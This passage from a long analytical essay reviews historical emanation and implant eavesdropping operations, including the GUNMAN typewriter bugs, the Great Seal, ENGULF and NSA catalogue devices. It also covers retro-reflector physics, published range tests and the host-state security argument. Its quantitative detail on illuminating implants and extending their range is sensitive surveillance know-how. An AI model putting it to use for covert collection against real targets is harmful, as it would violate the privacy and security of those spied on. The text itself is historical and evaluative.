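A non-linear detector can find electronics that are switched off, so it should have avoided the problem of timing. It beams a radio signal at an object and picks up harmonics, which are signals at multiples of the original frequency. Semiconductor parts generate them and plain metal mostly doesn't. But the bug contained filters to suppress these harmonics, and Maneki infers from the filters that the Soviets knew which instruments the Americans used.

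Visual inspection was no more effective, because the hollow bar looked like solid metal. Crypto Museum believes that even a trained IBM engineer could not have told it from the original.

An X-ray could have revealed the bug, and in 1978 a technician X-rayed some of the embassy's typewriters. But he assumed that a bug would draw its power from the mains, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor. Maneki says he found nothing because the implants of the time ran on batteries. But by her own dates, the first typewriter with a mains-powered bug was shipped in November 1977, before the X-rays. Maneki doesn't discuss this conflict, but the technician may not have examined that typewriter, or its modification may have been outside the parts he X-rayed.

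The Soviets' own precautions also suggested that they were exploiting typewriters. They did not let their staff type classified information on electric typewriters. They sent manual typewriters for this work to their embassies in diplomatic pouches, and staff kept them in sealed containers when they were not in use. Despite these and other signs, the State Department took no comparable measures.

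### How NSA found the bugs

The search began after NSA learned in August 1983 that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in its embassy. NSA sent analysts to examine the bug. They concluded that such a sophisticated device was unlikely to be the only one, and that the Soviets would surely have made as much effort to spy on the United States.

NSA decided to remove the equipment from the Moscow embassy and study it in the United States. It wanted to examine the equipment more thoroughly than it could at the embassy, and without the Soviets knowing. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. NSA had 100 days to replace teleprinters, computers, cipher machines, copiers and nearly everything else that plugged into a wall. It brought in about 10 tons of equipment and removed 11 tons, most of it carried by hand because the Soviets turned off the power to the lift after the first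 day. The ambassador told his staff that their communications were getting an upgrade.

About 25 people at NSA then examined the returned equipment, first by eye and then by X-ray, and compared the images with known standards for each item. If the image was clear enough, an added circuit would show up as a difference from an unaltered machine, whether or not the bug was switched on, transmitting or responding to a detector.

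The examiners started with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find the bug. On 23 July 1984 a technician who had moved on to the typewriters noticed an extra coil in a power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw the circuits in the bar.

His colleagues were not convinced at once, because some typewriters had a memory, which could account for extra circuits. The next morning they argued about whether this was a bug or just an unfamiliar model. The location persuaded them, since there was no obvious reason for so many circuits to be inside a metal bar. Comparing two machines can reveal differences, but someone still has to know which ones are innocent. NSA had run into the same problem in Moscow, where the diagrams of the embassy's equipment often did not match what the manufacturers had delivered.

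The technician credited luck, and said he could easily have missed the coil after so many days of looking at X-rays. He was also lucky in which version of the bug he examined, because the coil was in the power switch, and a battery-powered version would not have required any change there.

Of the 44 typewriters that NSA brought back, six contained bugs. NSA had taken them from the most sensitive areas because it could buy only 50 of the 250 replacements the embassy required. After NSA trained other agencies' staff to recognize the bugs, inspectors found seven more bugged typewriters in the embassy and three in Leningrad. If the embassy had about 250 Selectrics in all, roughly one in seven of those from sensitive areas was bugged, compared with one in thirty of the rest. That fits the idea that the Soviets could pick out valuable machines before delivery, although the numbers are small and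 typewriters may have moved between offices.

NSA handled the replacements far more carefully than anyone had handled the originals. Before shipping, its staff X-rayed each item, took it apart and recorded its peculiarities, so that they could later compare it with its own earlier images instead of a general standard for the model. They coated some components with a material that would show tampering, sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not replicate, and put microscopic marks on the staples of the outer wrapping. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened the doors. As far as NSA could tell, the Soviets did not touch any of the equipment.

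These precautions protect a machine only from its first inspection onward. If someone tampered with it before then, the records will be of a machine that was already bugged.

### The French teleprinters

The ally that gave the warning was probably France. Maneki does not name the country, and passages about the ally's embassy are blacked out in NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, the declassified original of her history. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France based on a much later article. The dates are consistent with this, as is Maneki's remark that the ally's bug was in equipment other than typewriters.

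The French case became public in April 1985, when the magazine *Le Point* printed a message dated 11 January 1983 in which the French embassy in Moscow reported that staff had found bugs in all of its teleprinters (Dobbs, 1985, *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*). The machines had entered service between October 1976 and February 1977, so the first arrived at about the same time as the first bugged American typewriter. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) put the number of teleprinters at six.

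The evidence is weaker than for GUNMAN. The French foreign ministry refused to comment. The story appeared two years after France expelled 47 Soviet officials, amid what Dobbs called officially inspired leaks. Both newspapers relied on *Le Point*, whose writer, Thierry Wolton, later acknowledged that French intelligence had helped him with a book on the KGB. NZPA's *Farewell's tips unmasked Soviet agent*, a news agency report on that book, noted that the book's details could not be verified.

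The printed message is reasonable evidence that the embassy found the bugs. Wolton also claims that the KGB could read every diplomatic message the embassy sent or received for about six years, which is much less certain. That would be true only if all six implants worked the whole time and all the embassy's traffic passed through these machines in plain text.

It is unclear how the text left the building. Neither Dobbs nor the Los Angeles Times item describes how the French bugs transmitted it. Maneki calls the ally's bug "wireless and remotely controlled", and NSA's analysts had examined that bug themselves. The French bugs are sometimes said to have sent the text out over the mains, but Gillette's report of a mains signal was about the American typewriters.

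If the ally was France and "wireless" means that the data travelled by radio, the account in which it travelled over the mains is wrong. "Wireless" could also describe a bug that had no wires of its own but put a signal on the existing power cable, or the embassy may have had more than one type of bug. NSA's description deserves more weight, so the French bugs probably needed a receiver nearby, but a conductive path remains possible. The French bugs should not be treated as copies of the typewriter bug. CBS and Crypto Museum call the two operations or devices similar, but Maneki says the implants proved to be very different and that people without technical training could install the ally's version quickly.

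### ENGULF

In the typewriters, the Soviets created both the signal and the means of collecting it. ENGULF, the British operation against the Egyptian embassy in London during the 1956 Suez crisis, is harder to classify because the embassy's cipher machine already produced a signal. The machine, a Hagelin, had wheels that the clerk had to turn to new starting positions, and they clicked as they turned.

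According to Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, MI5 got a microphone close enough to record the clicks by having Post Office engineers modify the cipher room's telephone during a supposed repair. GCHQ could then work out the positions of some of the wheels, which left far fewer possibilities to test.

The arithmetic for a well-known Hagelin model, the American M-209, shows how much a partial result could help. Its six wheels have 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions, which gives

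26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850

possible starting points. If the sound reveals the positions of the first three wheels, only 21 × 19 × 17 = 6,783 remain. This is an illustration, since the Egyptian machine may have been a different model. A codebreaker also needs the machine's internal settings, which the clicks would not directly reveal. But it explains why a recording that captured none of the message could still be valuable.

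The British did not have to alter the Hagelin to make it leak, so in that respect ENGULF resembles passive reception. But the sound did not reach anywhere they could listen from, so they had to put a sensor in the room. The modified telephone therefore counts as an implant, and its line as a conductive path. A directional microphone with a clear view of the machine might have picked up the sound from outside, though nothing in Wright's account suggests that one was available.

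As with STOCKADE, nearly all the detail comes from Wright, but NSA's own tests with sound make the method plausible. A defender surveying signals at the fence would have found no problem with the Egyptian machine, because the survey would not have measured what a small microphone could pick up a metre away from it.

### Hardware added to servers in transit

An attacker may not need to measure a server's leakage if he can attach an implant to the circuits that carry its data.

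The leaked NSA catalogue that includes the CTX4000 radar, whose entries date from around 2008, also lists small devices that attach to a commercial server's main circuit board and help the NSA's software survive a system reinstall. One type includes a short-range radio, through which operators could reach the machine without its ordinary network connection. According to some entries, staff would install the hardware by interdiction, which means intercepting a shipment, opening the equipment and sending it on to the customer.

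The catalogue lists tools for prospective users inside the US government. It does not record which ones they ordered, where they installed them or whether the devices worked. A leaked internal NSA newsletter from 2010 is better evidence that interdiction took place, since it describes staff intercepting network equipment and fitting implants before delivery. But it does not confirm that any particular server implant in the catalogue was used.

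An implant that communicates by radio needs a receiver nearby, as the typewriter bugs did. If an implant only keeps malicious software in place, that software can send data over the network, so the attacker needs access to the hardware only once and does not need a listening post afterwards. RAGEMASTER, another item in the catalogue, has no transmitter and needs a radar beam directed at it from outside.

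Comparison with known-good equipment remains useful against all of these implants because each adds a physical part, but it is harder with a server board than with a typewriter. A typewriter's support bar should contain no electronics, so any circuit inside it is suspicious. A server board already holds many components, manufacturers revise their designs and substitute parts, and an extra chip can look ordinary. The inspector needs an accurate record of that particular board, made before anyone could tamper with it. For GPU servers, that means a record from early in the supply chain.

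## Implants read by an outside radio transmitter

An inspector can look for a bug's power supply or try to pick up its transmissions, but a retro-reflector often has neither because it only changes how the attacker's beam reflects.

### How a reflection carries data

A radio wave that meets a wire of suitable length drives a current in it, and that current radiates some of the energy back out. The amount depends on the load, meaning whatever connects the two halves of the wire. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, describe this with a reflection coefficient. If the antenna and the load behave as simple resistances, it is

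Γ = (Z_load − Z_antenna) / (Z_load + Z_antenna)

Suppose the antenna has a resistance of 70 ohms. A 70-ohm load gives Γ = 0, so it absorbs the power that reaches it. A 700-ohm load gives Γ = 630/770, or about 0.82. The fraction of power reflected is Γ², so this load reflects about two-thirds of the power.

In a typical design for reading a data cable, the load is a transistor controlled by the voltage on the data wire. It conducts when the wire carries a 1 and stops when the wire carries a 0, so the reflection changes with each bit. An attacker who receives the reflection gets

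r(t) = B + m x(t) + n(t)

where x(t) is the data, m is the small change in the reflection and n(t) is noise. B is everything that stays constant, including reflections from walls and the part of the beam that goes straight from the transmitter into the receiver. A constant is easy to subtract on paper, but B is usually far stronger than the data and can overload the receiver. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RadEar*, reduced this problem with an unpowered tag that responds at a different frequency from the beam.

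A retro-reflector produces no signal for a spectrum analyser to find when the beam is off. *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack* (Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues, 2018) adds that a transistor sealed into a cable at the factory would be invisible from outside. A defender could check whether the cable's electrical behaviour had changed since an earlier, trusted measurement.

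An X-ray might still show the added parts, and a non-linear detector might react to a semiconductor in a cable that should contain only metal. One version of the implant that Granier and colleagues describe slows a gigabit network link to 100 megabits per second, which software at either end could detect.

### The Great Seal

On 4 August 1945, a delegation from the Young Pioneers, the Soviet youth organisation, gave Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of the ambassador's official residence until 1952, when the Americans exposed the bug inside it.

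The bug weighed 31 grams. It consisted of a copper cavity about 2 centimetres across, closed by a very thin metal membrane, and a rod antenna 23 centimetres long. The membrane and a metal post behind it formed a capacitor. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which changed the capacitance and therefore the load on the antenna. As a result, the reflected radio beam varied with the sound, much as a radio station's signal does. The device had no battery to run down, and because it had no semiconductors, a non-linear detector would probably have missed it.

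The Soviets' radio beam led to the operation's discovery. In 1951 a radio operator at the British embassy, listening to a Soviet air force channel, overheard Americans talking while the Soviets were aiming the beam at the study. A State Department employee then picked up the conversations with a simple receiver. Searchers looked for the source with a signal generator and a receiver that would howl with feedback if something in the room was transmitting the room's sound. This worked because the generator could take the place of the Soviet beam.

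Accounts give different frequencies for the bug. It most likely operated at 330 MHz, but Peter Wright, who examined it for the British, got it working reliably at 800 MHz, and the searchers' generator was tuned to 1,800 MHz. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the antenna and cavity responded at several frequencies.

The operation required the Americans to accept the gift and put it in a room where the ambassador talked. No Soviet agent had to break in or return to change a battery. The Soviets also needed a transmitter close enough to power the bug and a receiver within range of the reflected signal, both of which were much easier to arrange in a city their government controlled.

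The evidence is unusually good for an operation of this kind. The Americans had the device, and their ambassador to the United Nations displayed the carving at the Security Council in 1960. The British operator's report also shows that the device transmitted intelligible speech. But the target was conversation, so the case does not show that the Soviets could read office equipment the same way.

Western agencies copied the idea. Wright's work led to a British version, SATYR, which Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia used during the 1950s. From 1954 the CIA also paid a Dutch radar laboratory to develop similar bugs. The laboratory had a reliable cavity device by 1965, but by then the CIA had lost interest in passive bugs, largely because they needed such strong beams.

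### RAGEMASTER and its radars

The leaked NSA catalogue lists a device that uses the same principle to read computer screens. Schneier on Security's *RAGEMASTER* (2014) reproduces the entry for this $30 retro-reflector, which is hidden in a VGA cable, the type that carries an analogue picture from a computer to its monitor. Installers usually put it inside the ferrite, the lump on the cable that suppresses interference.

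VGA sends red, green and blue on separate wires, and RAGEMASTER taps only the red one. The red signal is enough to show black text on a white page, because all three colours change together at the edge of each letter, but it would miss a change in blue or green alone. According to the entry, NSA found by trial that red gave the clearest picture.

The reflection contains the brightness of each point on the screen in turn, but not the signals that mark the start of each line and each new picture. A processor at the attacker's end recreates those signals and uses them to rebuild the image.

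The radar for this work was the CTX4000, which operated between 1 and 2 gigahertz. According to *CTX4000*, the radar transmitted up to 2 watts on its own and up to 1 kilowatt with external amplifiers. Its operators could control it remotely.

The CTX4000's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it could handle at once, was up to 45 megahertz, which roughly matched the signal from an ordinary office monitor of its day. A screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, redrawn 60 times a second, shows about 47 million pixels a second. The fastest pattern, alternating black and white pixels, completes about 24 million cycles a second. It takes up about 47 megahertz of radio spectrum because it appears on both sides of the beam's frequency.

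NSA and Britain's GCHQ planned to replace the CTX4000 with PHOTOANGLO, which was still in development. Schneier on Security's *PHOTOANGLO* (2014) gives a target bandwidth of up to 450 megahertz, ten times that of the CTX4000. The wider bandwidth would have suited sharper screens and other fast signals. The unit was meant to weigh less than 10 pounds, fit in a slim briefcase and cost about $40,000.

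The entries are good evidence that NSA had built such equipment and intended to use it, but they do not document an operation. RAGEMASTER's status is "Operational", with units made as needed, which does not show whether anyone had installed one. By contrast, the same catalogue, NSA's *ANT Product Data*, describes some firewall implants as already deployed on many targets, though it does not name the targets.

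### Why the signal falls with the fourth power of distance

Suppose that a transmitter of power P_t stands at distance d₁ from the implant, and its antenna concentrates the beam by a factor G. The power crossing each square metre at the implant is

S = P_t × G / (4πd₁²)

The implant scatters some of this power. Engineers describe the amount by the radar cross-section σ, the area that would have to intercept the beam and scatter it equally in all directions to produce the same echo. For a retro-reflector, the useful part is the change in the echo between its two states. A receiving antenna of effective area A, at distance d₂ from the implant, collects

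P_r = S × σ × A / (4πd₂²) = P_t × G × σ × A / ((4π)² × d₁² × d₂²)

If the transmitter and receiver are in the same place, d₁ and d₂ both equal d, and the received power falls as 1/d⁴. This is because the beam spreads out on its way to the implant and the reflection spreads out on its way back.

| Move | One-way reception | Reflection, transmitter and receiver together |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as far | 6 dB | 12 dB |
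| From 10 m to 100 m | 20 dB | 40 dB |
| From 10 m to 1,000 m | 40 dB | 80 dB |

At 1,000 metres, the reflected signal has a hundred-millionth of the power it had at 10 metres, while a passive signal would have a ten-thousandth.

The attacker can halve that loss in decibels by separating the transmitter from the receiver. If he leaves the transmitter 10 metres from the implant and moves only the receiver to 1,000 metres, he loses 40 decibels instead of 80. A defender therefore cannot infer the receiver's distance from the transmitter's distance.

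A shield around the target also weakens the signal twice if the attacker's transmitter and receiver are both outside it. A 40-decibel shield weakens the incoming beam by 40 decibels and the reflection by another 40.

The attacker can turn up the beam to get a stronger signal, whereas a passive eavesdropper has no control over how strongly the target radiates. Turning up the beam also makes the operation easier to detect, though detecting a beam does not establish its purpose. Why the Soviets aimed microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow, for example, is still disputed.

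### Range and data rate in published tests

Academic researchers began reproducing these devices after the catalogue leaked. Their results are more useful than the catalogue for judging operating distance, because the entries for RAGEMASTER and its radars give no range.

| Test | Signal | Best result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakabayashi and colleagues, 2018 | Test pattern at 2 megabits per second | 10 m, with 2 of 31 bits wrong | Straightened 1-metre cable; no signal at 11 m |
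| Wakabayashi and colleagues, 2018 | Test pattern at 10 megabits per second | 1 m | Distance fixed at 1 m; failed at 20 megabits per second |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues, 2018 | USB keyboard at 1.5 megabits per second | 1.5 m, with 96 of 97 characters correct | Failed at 2 m |
| Granier and colleagues, 2026 | Ethernet at 100 megabits per second | 3 m, with fewer than one bit in ten wrong | Office, clear line of sight, 20-milliwatt beam |
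| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Speech in a room | 8 m | Reader outside the room |

Wakabayashi and colleagues summarise their limits as 10 metres and 10 megabits per second, but they reached these in separate tests and did not read 10 megabits per second at 10 metres.

The keyboard result is probably a better guide to how their equipment would perform against a real device. Under the fourth-power law, the gap between 1.5 and 10 metres is about 33 decibels. Their decoding software, which they call naive, may account for some of that gap. They explain the failure at 2 metres with the inverse-square law, but that law covers the signal's path in only one direction. Because their antennas were together, the signal weakened on the way out and on the way back, so moving from 1.5 to 2 metres would have reduced it by about 5 decibels rather than the 2.5 that the inverse-square law gives.

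The Ethernet link in the test carried 125 million symbols a second, while the earlier retro-reflector attacks on working digital links that Granier and colleagues list reached only about 2 million. Ethernet scrambles its data to reduce interference, but the scrambling follows a public rule and provides no secrecy. The researchers worked out the scrambler's current state from the idle pattern between packets.

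They describe the recovery at 3 metres as near-complete, which is generous because nearly one bit in ten may have been wrong. In an analysis of data from an idle link, an average symbol error rate of 10% left about a third of the four-bit groups wrong before correction. Some packets had far fewer errors. One that they recovered in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb radio reflections, had about 1% of its bits wrong, and its addresses and contents were readable.

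Their receiver's memory filled in about 2 milliseconds, long enough to capture at most 25 kilobytes of Ethernet data, so they did not demonstrate continuous collection. The implant also read only one direction of traffic, and it copied data as it appeared on the wire, so encrypted data would have stayed encrypted.

A state could in principle read an implant from farther away than the office test did, because that test used only 20 milliwatts. The CTX4000's maximum of 1 kilowatt is 50,000 times as much. Range grows with the fourth root of power, so with the same antennas this could extend it from 3 metres to about 45. Reaching 300 metres by power alone would take 2 megawatts. Antennas that concentrated the signal a hundred times better in both directions would cut this to 200 watts, if the receiver could handle the direct beam and the unwanted reflections.

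A better-focused beam can also help through obstacles. Granier and Sarrazin (*Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*, 2026) used a surface of 152 adjustable elements to focus on a transmitter behind 50 centimetres of radio-scattering material, and gained about 15 decibels over a simple horn antenna. The same gain on one leg of a reflected path would multiply an attacker's range by about 2.4. They did not report this test with a retro-reflector.

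### Illumination without an implant

Ordinary electronics can also put information on a beam. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, did this with unmodified headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps. They relied on the slight nonlinearity of amplifiers and other common components, whose output contains a small part proportional to the square of the input.

If s is the signal inside the device and c is the beam that its wiring picks up, the squared part is

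(s + c)² = s² + c² + 2sc

The last term is the beam, with its strength varying in step with s. This modulation matters most for low-frequency signals, which a headphone cable hardly radiates by itself. The same cable is a reasonable antenna once the signal is carried on a beam of several hundred megahertz.

Yan and colleagues tested four types of component and found the signal in all four, but only when the beam was on. The signal disappeared when they replaced the components with plain resistors.

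The researchers reported a range of 6 metres for their best headphones, using a beam of about 63 milliwatts. At that distance they detected a steady tone in 5 of 30 trials, which is much easier than following a conversation. At 5 metres, transcription software got only 4.4% of the words from one of those headphones. The researchers did recover intelligible speech from the next room, through 30 centimetres of concrete, from just over a metre away.

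They report audible speech at up to 30 metres with a 10-watt amplifier that cost $415. Their formula predicts that the increase in power would extend the range to only about 21 metres, so they probably changed something else too. A better receiver had already extended the range to more than 8 metres without the amplifier.

The method has been much less effective against weak signals. The range for microphones was about 30 centimetres, because a microphone produces a few thousandths of a volt, while a headphone uses one or two volts. Twisting the two wires of a speaker cable around each other cut the leaked signal by 10.7 decibels.

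These tests involved slow analogue signals, mostly sound and power use. Yan and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which other researchers recovered serial data from reflections. Illumination without an implant can therefore work on digital equipment too, in principle, but the headphone results give little indication of its range or speed on such equipment.

NSA may have used this technique before academics did. The catalogue pairs the CTX4000 with DROPMIRE, which supposedly collected data from printers without implants. The simplest reading is that NSA beamed radio waves at unmodified printers. This is physically plausible, because a switching transistor was among the components that leaked under Yan and colleagues' beam. But their transistor switched at most 1,200 times a second, far more slowly than a printer's laser, and they did not test a printer.

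According to the RAGEMASTER entry, the implant makes collection from screens "easier", which suggests that the radar could sometimes read a screen without one. The entry also calls the beam "RF flooding", so the withheld section headed "Flooding" in NSA's history of TEMPEST was probably about illumination.

However, operators may have used the radar only on printers that someone had already altered. The catalogue suggests that NSA probably tried illumination without an implant, but it gives no distance or result.

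## What each documented operation required

The table below covers the eight cases so far that were operations, or serious preparations for operations, against a real target. It leaves out the Bell and CIA demonstrations, in which Americans read American machines, and RAGEMASTER, which has a catalogue entry but no recorded use. "Yes" marks a condition the operation required, and "Used" marks one the collector had but may not have needed.

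| Date | Collector and target | Receiver nearby | Implant | Illumination | Conductive path | What the collector obtained | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–52 | Great Seal: Soviet Union, US ambassador's residence in Moscow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Speech | Official history; device recovered |
| 1956 | ENGULF: Britain, Egyptian embassy in London | No | Yes | No | Yes | Some cipher-wheel positions | Memoir |
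| 1960–63 | STOCKADE: Britain, French embassy in London | No | No | No | Yes | Plain text of enciphered messages | Memoir; CIA test supports the mechanism |
| 1962 | Antenna in Japan: unknown collector, US cryptocenter | Used | No | No | No | Unknown | Official history |
| 1976–83 | Teleprinters: Soviet Union, French embassy in Moscow | Probable | Yes | No evidence | Possible | Embassy messages, amount unverified | Press, quoting an embassy message |
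| 1976–84 | GUNMAN: Soviet Union, US embassy in Moscow and consulate in Leningrad | Yes | Yes | No | Possible for early bugs | Typed text with gaps, inferred from the hardware | Official history; devices recovered |
| 2007–10 | DROPMIRE: United States, EU embassy in Washington | Used or planned | Disputed | Possible | No evidence | Apparently a noisy image of a page | Leaked documents that conflict |
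| By 2010 | Interdiction: United States, unnamed buyers of network equipment | Depends on the device | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | Access to equipment; yield unknown | Leaked documents |

Both British rows depend on Peter Wright, whose reputation is mixed. In his authorised history of MI5, quoted in *Sid said, ‘I hate conspiracy theories.’*, Christopher Andrew calls him a "maverick" and the chief of a series of conspiracy theorists. Andrew was writing about the claim that Roger Hollis, who became head of MI5, was a Soviet agent. That claim has little bearing on telex lines, but a reader who distrusts Wright altogether would also have to discount the only operation in which a wire was enough by itself.

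### What implants did about distance

Every operation that clearly obtained something used a person or a device near the site or on its lines. Interdiction comes closest to an exception, since software that an implant keeps in place can send data out over the network. But someone had to open the crate first, so the collector still needed physical access, only earlier and somewhere else. The data then leaves as ordinary network traffic, which is impossible on a network with no outside connection. NSA evidently worked on that problem, since the Italian entries in its leaked close-access list describe GENIE, its label for overseas close access, as a multi-stage operation that includes jumping the air gap between such a network and the outside world (NSA, 2013).

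A leak that rode out on an enciphered radio transmission would have been a true exception, but Boak knew of no proven case.

Implants usually brought another requirement, because the information they collected had to reach the operator. The Great Seal, the typewriters and probably the French teleprinters needed a receiver nearby, while ENGULF needed a telephone line. Only the Great Seal definitely required illumination, and it also needed an implant and a receiver, which makes it the most demanding operation in the table.

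The leaked list also shows that NSA used one cover term, BLACKFOOT, for both collection from implants and collection of computer screens at the French mission to the United Nations. Another term covered both methods at the Brazilian mission. A retro-reflector in the monitor cable would explain the pairing, but the implants may have been in other equipment, and the list doesn't record whether reading the screens depended on them.

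Implants mostly shortened the distance that the machine's own signal had to cover, rather than removing the need to be nearby. In the typewriters that distance was a few millimetres, and a radio transmitter covered the rest, but the Soviets still needed what Maneki calls a "nearby listening post". ENGULF's modified telephone reduced the need for proximity further, because it put the listeners at the other end of a telephone line, but they depended on that line.

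The evidence is thinnest for operations that used only a nearby receiver. Nobody knows what the antenna in Japan picked up, and DROPMIRE may have also used an implant or a beam. Britain had one purely passive operation, RAFTER. According to Crypto Museum, from 1958 it detected radio receivers used by Soviet illegals (spies living under false identities) by picking up emanations from the local oscillator, a circuit involved in tuning the set. But detecting that a receiver is switched on is much easier than recovering a page of text from a machine's emanations.

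### The host-state argument, premise by premise

In six of the eight operations, a state spied from within its own borders on a foreign mission there. Some American officials concluded from this kind of pattern that they had little to fear at home. The Joint Security Commission (1994), in *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, a review of US government security, reported that many agencies were waiving TEMPEST protection inside the United States because they thought a foreign government was unlikely to risk such an operation "in an environment not under their control". The Commission agreed that the domestic threat was minimal.

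Written out, the argument is:

1. Collecting emanations requires presence near the target or on its lines.
2. A state can arrange that presence much more easily on its own territory.
3. Most known operations took place on the collector's territory.
4. A site on the defender's own soil denies a foreign attacker this advantage.
5. The known operations therefore say little about what a foreign attacker could do at such a site.

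The Commission's conclusion that sites at home faced little danger is a stronger claim than the fifth line. It requires evidence that foreign states couldn't get the necessary access some other way, or wouldn't try.

**Presence.** The table supports this premise, with the partial exception of interdiction. The Commission also listed expertise and considerable collection time as requirements. If it was right about time, a collector would need somewhere to stay, because a single visit with a receiver in a bag would seldom be enough.

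There is good evidence that close access is easier on home territory. Maneki reports that every embassy depended on its host for water, electricity and heat, and that in Moscow the Soviets sometimes shut them off. When the United States began building a new embassy office there in 1979, the building was so full of bugs that the government eventually rejected it. The Soviets also had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who came to investigate bugs. In Washington, the host's security service could take part. NSA's list has a separate term, BLACKHEART, for collection from an FBI implant, and Dawn's *Fresh leaks show how US bugs its allies* says it was unclear whether NSA, the FBI or the CIA had carried out the three operations against the EU embassy.

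The host also has a legal advantage. NSTISSC's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), a US government instruction, defines "inspectable space" as the space around sensitive equipment in which collection is impractical, or in which the defender has legal authority to find and remove a collection device. A defender in its own country can ask the police to search the building across the street, but an embassy has to ask the host government, which may have put the device there.

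**Where the known operations took place.** The count is accurate but less informative than it looks. The six operations had only three collectors, and the accounts of both British operations come from one memoir. The leaked list adds many more embassies, but the embassies in Washington and the missions in New York are listed under US-3136, NSA's designator for domestic close access. Overseas GENIE collection had a separate designator, US-3137. The number of Washington and New York entries therefore reflects how NSA organised the list, not how much close-access work it did abroad.

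The premise about the defender's own soil has the most exceptions, because a state can use its own diplomatic buildings abroad as a base. Common Dreams (2013), citing *Der Spiegel*, reported that the NSA ran a monitoring programme in over 80 US embassies. That doesn't establish that any of them collected emanations, since they could have been intercepting intentional transmissions, but each gave the United States a protected place for a receiver in another country. NSTISSC addressed this possibility by telling reviewers to consider how close a facility was to the establishments of countries that might pose a technical threat.

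States also send people abroad for this work. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) quotes a 2012 classification guide for an NSA programme called TAREX, which "conducts worldwide clandestine" close-access operations. The guide is good evidence that NSA had people for such operations outside the United States, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded. States can also install implants before the equipment arrives. If the Soviets tampered with the typewriters in their own customs, they needed control of the customs shed more than control of the typist's room. A state that controls a factory or a shipping route has the same opportunity, even when the equipment is going to another country.

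The argument therefore supports its modest conclusion, but the stronger one depends on how much risk a foreign government will accept, which can't be determined from the table. Official assessments do seem to have considered political risk. NSTISSC mentions it among the factors, and its definitions of medium and low threat, though heavily redacted, still refer to the consequences of discovery.

The 1962 antenna in Japan is a useful test of the host-state pattern because the target was a small military station on foreign soil, not the usual embassy in a capital. If the Japanese government put up the antenna, the case fits the pattern. If the Soviet Union or another foreign state did, it is a counterexample, because the collector got across the street from the target without controlling the territory.

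The hospital belonged to the Japanese government and the wires ran through its wall, which makes a Japanese operation more likely, but a foreign service could have done the same with one recruited hospital employee. In 1995 NSTISSC circulated a list of countries able to collect emanations from the US government. NSA blacked out the names before releasing it, but the publisher of the website that posted the document claims to have read several through the redactions, including Japan. Even if that is right, a capability in 1995 is very weak evidence about an antenna in 1962. The case therefore neither supports nor weakens the claim that collectors work mainly in their own countries.

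It is better evidence that it matters to the defender who controls the territory, because investigators could have gone into the building if it had been on an American street.

### Which operations become public

The public learned of four of the operations because the target found hardware: the Great Seal, the teleprinters, the typewriters and the Japanese antenna. It learned of the other four from the collector's side, through Wright's memoir or leaked documents. STOCKADE and DROPMIRE, the two operations against embassies that may have required nothing inside the building, are both in the second group, as one would expect if passive reception leaves the target nothing to find.

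Some hypothetical numbers show how badly this could distort the picture. The ratio of known implants to known passive operations is

(N_implant × p_implant) / (N_passive × p_passive)

where N is the number of operations that states actually ran and p is the chance that one becomes public. Suppose states ran 100 of each kind, and 20% of the implants but only 1% of the passive operations became public. The record would then contain 20 implants and one passive operation, although states had used the two methods equally. Nobody knows the real values of p, so nobody can correct for the difference.

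Passive reception leaves some traces. The antenna in Japan had to hang somewhere, and RAFTER worked because receivers emit signals too. But a defender has to search the neighbourhood to find a receiver, and the collector can remove the equipment, as someone did overnight with the antenna in Japan.

A target that finds hardware may still not learn what it was for. In 1964 the Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy. They also found a large metal grid in the cement of the ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading off it, and another wire that ended in a mesh of hair-like strands. NSA asks what the grid and mesh were for but gives no answer in the released text. If they collected emanations, the table is missing an operation that used an implant and a conductive path. The microphones' purpose is also uncertain, because NSA discovered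 that ordinary microphones, probably planted to overhear conversations, could record cipher machines well enough for analysts to exploit the sound. Searchers had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

Secrecy also keeps cases out of the public record. The 1995 list covered countries that NSA's threat office considered hostile to US interests and "known to exploit compromising emanations". The US government therefore believed it knew of foreign activity that it has never described in public. It also withheld seven pages from the same release. Even the leaked NSA list appeared with some targets and locations redacted.

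Discoveries also depend on where people look. The Commission cited a classified study in which 40 years of initial and routine inspections inside the United States had turned up few bugs. That is reasonable evidence against widespread implants at home, although sweeps of the Moscow embassy had missed the typewriters for years. It is much weaker evidence against passive reception, because an inspector who searches a room won't find an antenna in the building next door. The Commission nonetheless recommended ending routine domestic inspections and using TEMPEST protection at home only in response to specific threat data. If agencies followed that advice, the lack of later discoveries is even weaker evidence.

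GUNMAN shows the risk of relying on what is known at any one time. Maneki writes that before the bugged typewriters were discovered, the United States believed the Soviets had bugged its embassies only with microphones and other listening devices. An American who drew up a similar table in early 1983 would have left out the typewriters, although the first bugged one had reached Moscow more than six years earlier.

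What states protect themselves against is evidence that avoids part of this bias. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors or diathermy machines, which heat body tissue with high-frequency currents, even though teletypewriters emitted much less interference. The most likely explanation is that Soviet engineers already knew that teletypewriters leaked text, but the limits don't show that Soviet spies were collecting it from anyone else.

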